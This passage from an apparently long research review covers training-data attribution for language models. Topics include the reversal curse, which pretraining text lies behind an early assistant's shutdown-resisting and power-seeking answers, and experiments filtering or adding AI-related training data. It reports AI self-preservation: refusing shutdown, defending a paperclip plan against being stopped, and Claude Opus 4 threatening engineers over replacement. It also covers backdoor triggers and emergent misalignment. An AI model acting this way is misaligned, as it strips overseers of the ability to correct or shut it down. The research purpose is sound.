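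Documents that pair two languages seem to matter especially for translation. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that translation depends strongly on bilingual text, particularly parallel translations, even though bilingual text made up only 2 per cent of the data. Other cross-lingual tasks were largely unaffected by it. If the order of the languages matters in training as it does in the influence scores, a model trained on a corpus that mostly puts English before Mandarin would learn to translate into Mandarin better than out of it.

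### Why the order might matter

Grosse and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how a transformer processes text. Its lower layers process the words so far and begin building more abstract representations of them, and its upper layers determine the exact words to predict. The upper layers therefore have to produce the name "George Washington" when it is the answer, while the lower layers have to represent it when it begins a sentence. Different layers have separate weights, so an update to one does not directly change the other.

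K-FAC's formulas lead to a related explanation within a single layer. Take one position in the query and one in a training sentence. Let $a_q$ and $a_t$ be the layer's inputs at these positions, and $g_q$ and $g_t$ the gradients of the log-probability with respect to its outputs. Without damping, the pair contributes

$$\big(a_q^{\top}A^{-1}a_t\big)\,\big(g_q^{\top}S^{-1}g_t\big).$$

The contribution is large only if both the inputs and the output gradients are similar. In the query, the input contains information about the presidency of Astrobia, and the output gradient points in the direction that makes "Zorald" more likely. A training sentence with the same word order has a position where both the input and the gradient are similar to those in the query.

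In the reversed sentence, the model predicts "Zorald" before it has read anything about Astrobia. The gradients at that position may be similar, but the inputs differ. At later positions, the name is in the input and the model is trained to predict words such as "President", so neither the inputs nor the gradients match well. The only remaining match comes from predicting the name, and it is present whether or not the rest of the sentence follows. This agrees with the results for the last two groups of synthetic sentences.

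Both explanations describe a small update to a finished model. The researchers note that full training might still teach a model to generalize across word orders in ways that this kind of local estimate cannot capture.

### The reversal curse

Evidence from actual training appeared a month later, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts stated in one order and then asked about them in the other. Their main experiment used invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". In 30 of the facts the name came first, and in another 30 the description came first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A further group of facts appeared in both orders so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

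In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama-1 family on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. They also asked GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, about real celebrities and their parents.

| Test | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), name before description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), description before name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
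| Llama-1, question-and-answer instructions | Above 80% | Below 7% |
| GPT-4, naming a celebrity's parent or the parent's child | 79% | 33% |

The GPT-4 result is the weakest evidence, because the researchers didn't know what text the model had trained on. They suspect the text mentions celebrities before their parents more often than the other way round.

Scoring only exact answers could also miss partial learning, so they compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. Across four sizes of GPT-3 and three runs of each, they found no significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 runs the random name was slightly more likely on average. Because this comparison cancels out the effect of having seen the names at all, it tests the same thing as the last two groups of synthetic sentences, and the results agree.

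Berglund and colleagues point out that their study relied on fine-tuning and artificial data, while the influence study relied on several approximations and on private models. Because fine-tuning takes many real training steps, their result shows that the asymmetry is not just a product of the influence study's local estimate. They also cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

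The failure is in what models learn from training. They can still easily deduce "B is A" when a prompt states "A is B".

### Training changes that reduce it

By 2026, researchers had found several ways to reduce the reversal curse, so it is not a fixed limit of language models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same compute, these models did far better on reversed questions than standard ones. The researchers argue that more data alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

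Another solution is to change what the model predicts. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. If a name at the start of a sentence is hidden, the model has to predict it from the description that follows, which left-to-right training never requires. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) cites evidence that such models overcome the reversal curse. It also reports overcoming the curse in ordinary left-to-right models by adding a form of regularization to the training data. If that result holds widely, the usual training data is as much a cause of the curse as left-to-right prediction.

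However, a model should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two sides of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Zorald Pfaff was a president" does not imply that any given president was Zorald Pfaff. A fair test therefore has to use relations whose inverse follows from the original fact.

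## What training text lies behind answers that resist shutdown?

An early version of Anthropic's assistant sometimes answered as if it were a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of the people it works for. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues traced three such answers to pretraining text. In their largest model, the most influential texts were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines and articles about the dangers of AI. They concluded that the assistant was probably imitating a kind of character found in its training text. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested the effect of such text more directly by changing the training data.

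### Three answers from an early assistant

In the shutdown query, the user says that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible. (This is the query that the researchers also translated into Korean and Turkish.)

In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and tells the assistant to think like "a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production and continuing until resources run out. It closely follows a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues a harmless goal without limit. In the superintelligent query, the user asks only "What are your goals?", and the assistant answers that it wants to gain power and resources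 and defend itself against humans.

Only the paperclips prompt called for the role of a misaligned AI, but this version of the assistant played that role in many situations, often adding a disclaimer that the behaviour was unrealistic or unethical.

### The most influential texts

For the shutdown query, the top sequence in the 52-billion-parameter model came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. A spaceship's crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind. Hal says it enjoys working with human beings and asks why they cannot stay, while a crew member keeps his hand near the cutoff switch. In the second sequence, a man dying of thirst in a desert is too weak to get away from a snake. Among the sequences selected by the TF-IDF filter, the top one was a monologue in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue through a day of pain.

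Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in these texts, a desire to keep living or operating when facing an end. The theme is clear in the Hal scene but less so in the other two. The man in the desert has largely accepted that he will die, and one voice in the monologue wants everything to stop, although the narrator expects to get through the day. The texts also share some words with the query. Hal's "I enjoy working with human beings" resembles the assistant's "I enjoy living and learning", and the monologue contains "living", "shut" and "down".

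Even so, the difference from the 810-million-parameter model is large. All of that model's top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query but were at most vaguely related to it in meaning. One was a history of the Anglican church in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop nearby. Another was a news report about an Israeli coalition that had no right "to continue existing".

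The other two queries showed the same contrast. The table gives the printed examples, with influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over (0.910) | A passage on how a self-aware machine might hide its abilities until it could protect itself from humans (0.075) |
| Superintelligent | Text about hacking Minecraft servers, including a game in which players gather resources and defend themselves (0.229) | An essay arguing that a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch (0.088) |

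In the large model, almost all the top sequences for these two queries were articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of the articles for the paperclips query discussed the paperclip scenario.

### Imitation or planning

A model could come to give answers that resist shutdown in several ways. It could stitch together phrases from its training text without regard to their meaning. At the other extreme, it could simulate an agent in detail and work out that the agent cannot reach its goals if someone switches it off. Or it could have learned how certain kinds of characters tend to behave without learning why.

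Grosse and colleagues favour the explanation that the model imitates its training text at a fairly abstract level. As in their wider check for copying, they found no near-identical sentences in the training text, which is evidence against the model simply stitching together sentences it has seen. The most influential training texts either showed a character behaving in the relevant way or explained why an AI might do so. If the answers had come from planning, they would have expected to see training texts about complex plans, but they saw none. They saw no need to assume planning as well, because imitation is the simpler explanation and accounts for what they found.

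They describe this as only weak evidence against planning, because a general skill could come from a great many documents, each with too small a score to rank highly. Even if the model were planning, texts about AI would still rank highly because they match the subject of the answer, so the top of the ranking would look much the same.

Ruis and colleagues found, using questions about slopes, that influence scores can reveal a learned procedure. But many documents state the short formula for a slope, whereas a model might learn planning from stories, manuals and code that never describe it. Correlating the scores of different questions, as Ruis and colleagues did, could still help. If planning produced the paperclips answer, its influence scores should correlate with those for a business plan unrelated to AI.

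The most influential texts also make this distinction hard to draw. The essay about the coffee robot argues that a machine cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. A model could learn from this essay that AIs in such situations resist being switched off, or it could learn the argument and apply it elsewhere, and the essay could have a high influence score in both cases.

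The scores also come from pretrained research models, not from the larger, fine-tuned assistant that gave the answers. Fine-tuning may explain why the assistant played the role of a misaligned AI so often, even if it learned that role from pretraining text.

No single text has much effect on these answers. The coffee-robot essay has a score of 0.088, which means one more copy of it would make the whole answer only about 9 per cent more likely. A useful test therefore has to change many documents at once.

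### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Many people have suggested that stories about dangerous AI could help produce it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes this concern as self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models trained on depictions of misaligned AI learn to predict that AIs will behave that way, and then do so themselves.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. In May 2026, the company said it believed the original source of this behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Euronews (2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that the model had most likely learned the behaviour through science fiction. Anthropic also said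 that later models, trained to react differently, never blackmailed anyone in the tests. This success does not confirm the explanation, because training can correct a behaviour whatever its origin.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first model was trained on the ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out text about AI in general and negative mentions of other non-human minds, such as Hal. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other web text.

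The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training tokens. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose a misaligned action in one model's documents and an aligned one in the other's.

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and generated the synthetic documents to match those questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

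| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so the first and third models are close to chance on the article questions. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the added documents taught misaligned behaviour. The documents had no effect on answers to the textbook questions.

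The filtering result is more informative. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which fits the idea that ordinary web text makes a model more likely to make them. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories like Clarke's. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 22 to 31 per cent of cases. Some of these choices may be a small model's mistakes, and others could come from text about people, as the influence of the desert scene on the shutdown query would suggest.

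Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. Tice and colleagues point out that these documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained few examples of an AI facing such a decision. For the article questions, adding the documents came close to training the model on the test itself, with an average of about 2,800 documents per question. The similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than answers to particular questions, although the two sets of questions shared a format and many themes.

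The researchers then fine-tuned all four models in the same way, on conversations and safety examples. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on aligned examples 9 per cent. The model with added misalignment documents ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, concentrating these documents late in training could leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

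Each pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained each version only once and could not measure how much the results vary between runs. The test also had the models choose between two written options, which is far from how an assistant behaves when it can act on its own.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's overall alignment and that both phases of later training matter much more. The results from "Alignment Pretraining" count against this view for small models with simple fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about frontier assistants, because Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning for reasoning, and their safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than power-seeking by AIs.

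### Removing harmful fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning datasets are easier to experiment with because they are small enough for researchers to remove examples and retrain many times. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

*Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi et al., 2025) applied influence functions to a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), removing the most influential examples and retraining lowered misalignment. But removing the examples that a safety classifier flagged worked about as well, and plain dot products between gradients matched EK-FAC. Jaburi and colleagues checked the ranking only by retraining on examples from its top and bottom.

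*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, checked the whole ranking. The team fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. To build the query, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions, had another model rate how well aligned each answer was, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. The query therefore represents the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, whereas each 2023 query used the wording of a single answer.

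They then removed a fifth of the examples, retrained the model and measured how often its answers were misaligned, with 12 training runs per condition. The table shows the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects unsafe text.

| Examples removed (20 per cent) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
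| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples contained bad advice, so the scores separated the more damaging examples from the less damaging ones. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. There was a clear downward trend from the most to the least influential tenth, though the rate did not fall at every step.

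EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine similarity between compressed gradients, which took much less time to compute. Its advantage over the WildGuard classifier depended on the data. When half the examples contained good advice, WildGuard could separate good advice from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC.

The study also suggests that the texts that most influenced the research models Anthropic used as stand-ins in 2023 may differ from those that most influenced the larger model behind the assistant. Rankings of fine-tuning examples correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less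 well than using OLMo's own. The comparison is indirect because the study scored fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity, not pretraining text with EK-FAC.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some bad advice was so much more damaging. The influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

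### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

A query built from a single answer reflects the answer's incidental content as well as its attitude. In an example from *Concept Influence* (February 2026), a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommends a violent attack and mentions identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

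The study's alternative method replaces the answer's log-probability with a measure of a trait, $f(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x;\theta)$. Here $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the model's internal activations at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, and $v$ is a direction in those activations that represents the trait "evil". The rest of the influence formula, including the EK-FAC approximation, stays the same. For the answer about revenge, this method found training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

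The researchers compared it with ordinary influence functions and with two scores that use no gradients and take less compute. The first score, the vector filter, measures how strongly a training example activates the direction $v$. The second, the projection difference, also subtracts the activation produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt, so an example scores highly only if it would change what the model already does.

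| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |

These times leave out fitting the EK-FAC matrices, so the real gap is wider.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. The researchers removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had another model rate their answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

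Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the "evil" ratings. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset led to a rating of about 1, while training on the selected examples led to a rating about ten times higher.

Concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. This comparison may favour it somewhat, because the direction $v$ represents the same trait that the raters measured. The scores that need less compute also beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. EK-FAC therefore seems most useful when the harmful examples do not look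 harmful.

For ordinary fine-tuning data, the scoring method that needed the least compute worked best. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, a few per cent of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the safest 5 per cent, chosen by the vector filter, gave the same instruction-following score but an evil rating of only 0.8.

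### Deleting and correcting

Data filtering that works for emergent misalignment does not work for every behaviour. The blog post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for most of the behaviours it examined, removing the documents ranked highest by methods including EK-FAC did no better than removing random ones. One of these behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. The same methods did work on a test mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, where using a language model as a judge was the best way to choose what to remove.

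Replacing harmful training examples with correct ones may reduce misalignment more than deleting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation, after which 28.5 per cent of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a random quarter of the bad advice lowered this to 26.8 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from no effect, while replacing the same quarter with correct answers lowered it to 19.5 per cent. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered it to 26.3 per cent, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1 per cent.

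This resembles the pretraining result, in which adding examples of good behaviour did more than filtering out text about AI. But Epifano chose the examples at random, so the experiment does not show how much deleting the most influential ones would have helped.

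## Do the top-ranked documents cause the behaviour?

A high influence score predicts that adding a document to the training data would make an answer more likely. Grosse and colleagues did not test this prediction by retraining a language model, and some of their top-ranked sequences looked like errors. They usually hid those that got nearly all their influence from one or two tokens, using the two-thirds cutoff described earlier, but they did not know whether the scores were wrong.

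### Large gradients and false positives

An influence score grows in proportion to the size of the training gradient. Gradients sum over tokens, so long or repetitive texts tend to have large ones. A token to which the model assigned a very low probability also adds a lot. A large gradient usually overlaps slightly with many query gradients, so the same irrelevant text can rank highly for many queries. The 2023 cutoff catches such a text only if one or two tokens dominate its score.

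Suppose the query gradient is $(1,0)$ and we ignore the curvature, so each score is the dot product of the query gradient and a training gradient. A short, relevant sentence has the gradient $(1,1)$, and a long passage about something else has the gradient $(3,10)$. Their scores are 1 and 3, so the passage ranks first, although most of its gradient is orthogonal to the query gradient. Dividing each score by the length of the training gradient gives 0.71 for the sentence and 0.29 for the passage, which reverses the order.

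Several later studies normalize their scores in this way. Dai and colleagues, for example, used

$$r_i=\frac{q^{\top}B\,g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top}B\,g_i}},$$

where $q$ is the query gradient, $g_i$ is the gradient of training sentence $i$, and $B$ is the damped inverse from EK-FAC. The denominator measures the size of the training gradient, adjusted for curvature.

Normalizing gradients can greatly change which passages rank highest. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar, ranked all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training set. With plain dot products between gradients, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5 per cent of factual queries, and many of the top passages were long and irrelevant. Normalizing the gradients raised that share to 39 per cent.

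Normalization favours very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of facts, 22 per cent of the top ten results were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned a correct name. In such a short text, a single name accounts for much of the gradient, so the normalized score is high even though the fragment contains no information about the fact.

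A normalized score also no longer estimates the effect of adding a text, as the influence formula does. In the example above, adding the long passage would still move the query three times as far as adding the short sentence. The normalized ranking favours texts that affect the query more than they affect the model in general, which is often what a researcher wants to know.

### Poor results after fine-tuning

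Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions fail in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

In each of their three tasks, they assume in advance which training examples should matter most. If a model gives a harmful answer after training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, the top-ranked example should be a harmful one. If the model names an emotion, transforms a sentence or solves an arithmetic problem, the top example should belong to the same category. If a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" sets off a harmful answer, the top example should contain that phrase.

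They tested LiSSA, plain dot products between gradients, and DataInf, a fast influence method designed for LoRA. They compared these with RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are and uses no gradients. The table shows how often Llama 2's top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

| Task | Dot products | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
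| Harmful data, 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions (5 categories) | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations (10 categories) | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic (10 categories) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
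| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

In the second row, a randomly chosen example would be harmful 8 per cent of the time. Dot products and LiSSA did far worse, so they must have ranked harmless examples first for almost every query. For example, both chose an explanation of linear regression for an answer about insider trading. A few harmless examples with large gradients could produce this pattern, because Li and colleagues' influence formula includes no normalization. On Mistral, the three gradient methods did somewhat better, at 10 to 21 per cent.

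RepSim was less complete than it appears in the table. On Mistral, the document it ranked first was harmful for 96 per cent of queries, but only 16 per cent of its top 20 were harmful.

The tasks rest on an assumption about which examples matter, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, models trained on RepSim's selections were more accurate than models trained on the influence methods' selections. This makes it less likely that a wrong assumption explains the influence methods' poor results. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

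They name three causes. The first is error in approximating the inverse curvature. They argue that if the curvature is zero in most directions, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the method reduces to comparing gradients. The near-identical results of LiSSA and dot products fit this explanation. However, gradients lie mostly in the few directions where the curvature is high, and there the damped inverse can be far from the identity. A good curvature approximation might therefore still make a difference.

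The second cause is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. During training, the accuracy of the influence methods was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, and so did fine-tuning on harmless ones. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.24 per cent to 91 per cent after the harmful fine-tuning and hardly changed after the harmless fine-tuning. This objection is weak because the influence formula multiplies the change in parameters by the query gradient, so two changes of the same length but different directions can have very different scores.

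None of these experiments used EK-FAC or pretraining data, so the percentages are not direct evidence about the 2023 rankings. But EK-FAC uses the same training gradients, so large gradients and incomplete training can affect it too. Given RepSim's success, a plausible-looking influence ranking does not justify the extra computation unless it at least outperforms a simple comparison of representations.

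### Stating a fact and teaching it

A text can state a fact without having much effect on whether the model gets it right, or the reverse. The TrackStar study measured both properties. The researchers checked whether any of the top ten texts stated the fact. To measure the texts' effect, they trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for a single step on each of the ten texts separately, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and averaged the gains.

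"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector. Each method searched both the Wikipedia sentences mentioned earlier and the model's whole training set.

| Method | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: gain in probability | Training set: fact in top ten | Training set: gain in probability |
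|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on the texts TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on those BM25 retrieved. It also raised the probability more than training on sentences known to state the fact.

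Individual cases suggest how this can happen. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The most influential passage was a biography of a politics professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have known nothing about Shumye and guessed the city from the name. In another case, the query was about a man's native language, and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

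Other texts may make a common answer more likely whatever the question. Across all the facts, 62 per cent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some results were noise, such as a description of a gaming podcast that ranked first for the fact about which city Cadillac was founded in.

The one-step test favours methods based on gradients. A small step changes the answer's log-probability by roughly the step size times the dot product of the text's gradient and the answer's gradient, after the optimizer's scaling. TrackStar ranks texts by a closely related quantity. The test therefore shows that the scores predict the effect of a little more training, but not that the same texts originally taught the model the fact.

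A model could have learned a fact from a text early in training, even if that text has little influence at the end, because gradients shrink as the probability the model assigns to the answer approaches 1. The researchers suggest this as one reason passages stating the fact became less common in the top ten for the most frequently mentioned facts.

BM25 is better than influence scores for finding a source that supports an answer, but influence scores are more useful for predicting how the model will respond to further training.

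### Training without the relevant sentences

Researchers can find out where a model learned something by retraining it without the data that might have taught it. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues did this with GPT-2-type models for four grammatical patterns and for facts about the world.

They first removed every sentence they could identify that contained the pattern or stated a fact linking the two names, and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the queries that the original model got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences, as a group, had evidently caused the original model's correct answers. Finally, they ranked 5 million training sentences by influence on each query and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

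Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that effects common to both would cancel. Factual queries used the same subtraction with right and wrong answers.

The table shows results for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of a general corpus and for one model trained on Wikipedia. The last column gives the best figure among the three influence methods tested. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on grammar and about 0.1 per cent or less on facts.

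| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, sentences removed | Removed sentences in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
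| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four grammatical patterns and was a close second to TrackStar on facts. The third method, which compares compressed gradients without a curvature matrix, always did worst.

BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else, including facts. A difference in ranking may explain why this seems to contradict the TrackStar study. Sindlinger's team subtracted one answer's BM25 score from the other's, which for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the effect of "France" and "Germany". BM25 did much better on facts when the team ranked sentences by the correct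 answer alone.

The figures for facts are low but far above chance, since a fact could have as few as ten supporting sentences among 5 million. Removing those sentences had surprisingly little effect. The models still gave the right answer for most of the facts they had known, and only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia passed the test for inclusion. In the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names in the fact, and 66 per cent contained only one. As with Alemayehu Shumye, the model may often answer by association rather than by recalling a statement of the fact.

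Sindlinger's team used compressed, normalized gradients and no eigenvalue correction, unlike Grosse and colleagues, so the results may not fully apply to Grosse and colleagues' 2023 rankings. The missing correction seems to matter little, because adding it in a small comparison barely changed the rankings (correlations of at least 0.97). But in the same comparison, scoring queries in batches, as Grosse and colleagues did, gave rankings that correlated with the compressed ones at only 0.20 to 0.75. Batching was never the best method for finding the removed sentences, though it was at most 6 percentage points behind the best. The comparison used only 16 queries per pattern, so these figures are rough.

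The form of the query also mattered. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, ranking sentences only by their influence on the correct version did not work well. The 2023 queries likewise had no incorrect version to subtract.

Sindlinger and colleagues say the 2023 study found that surface features, not meaning, drive the influence scores. That description fits the 810-million-parameter model but not the 52-billion-parameter one, whose top-ranked texts usually shared a theme with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge this change with scale when they discuss limitations.

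### Removing the top-ranked sentences

A related sentence without the pattern, such as "the boy hurt his knee", could still help a model learn that "himself" fits "the boy". Counting only the top-ranked sentences that contain the pattern treats such sentences as mistakes. In most of the cases where K-FAC's top ten sentences lacked the pattern, Sindlinger's team found something else in them that could plausibly have helped.

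In their October 2026 retraining experiment, Dai and colleagues tested whether such sentences matter. Removing the 60,000 most influential ones lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. Each new model started from the same random parameters as the original and read the remaining sentences in the same order, so differences in starting point cannot explain the drop. The test also used different sentence pairs from those used to compute the scores.

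Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. If the influential sentences were merely useful for learning English in general, the losses should have been more evenly spread.

For five of the phenomena, there were enough sentences containing the phenomenon for Dai's team to remove a random 60,000 of those instead. This harmed learning less than removing the influential sentences that lacked the phenomenon. Of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences overall, a median of only 5.7 per cent contained the phenomenon. Nearly all the others would count as failures by the standard of the previous experiment, even though they affected learning more.

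This is the most direct evidence that EK-FAC scores can identify pretraining text that shapes behaviour, but it applies to large groups of sentences. The 60,000 sentences made up about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and the experiment does not show whether any particular sentence among the top ten mattered. Dai and colleagues also warn that the scores may not predict how large an effect retraining will have.

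The largest losses tended to be on phenomena the models had barely learned. On two of these, the original models were right only 55 and 31 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In such cases, removing data may have changed how the models responded to the test's sentence templates more than it changed their knowledge of grammar.

The experiment was also feasible only because the models were small. Dai's team used about 5,700 GPU-hours, most of them to train 270 models. Doing the same with a 52-billion-parameter model would take an impractical amount of compute.

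### Rewriting instead of removing

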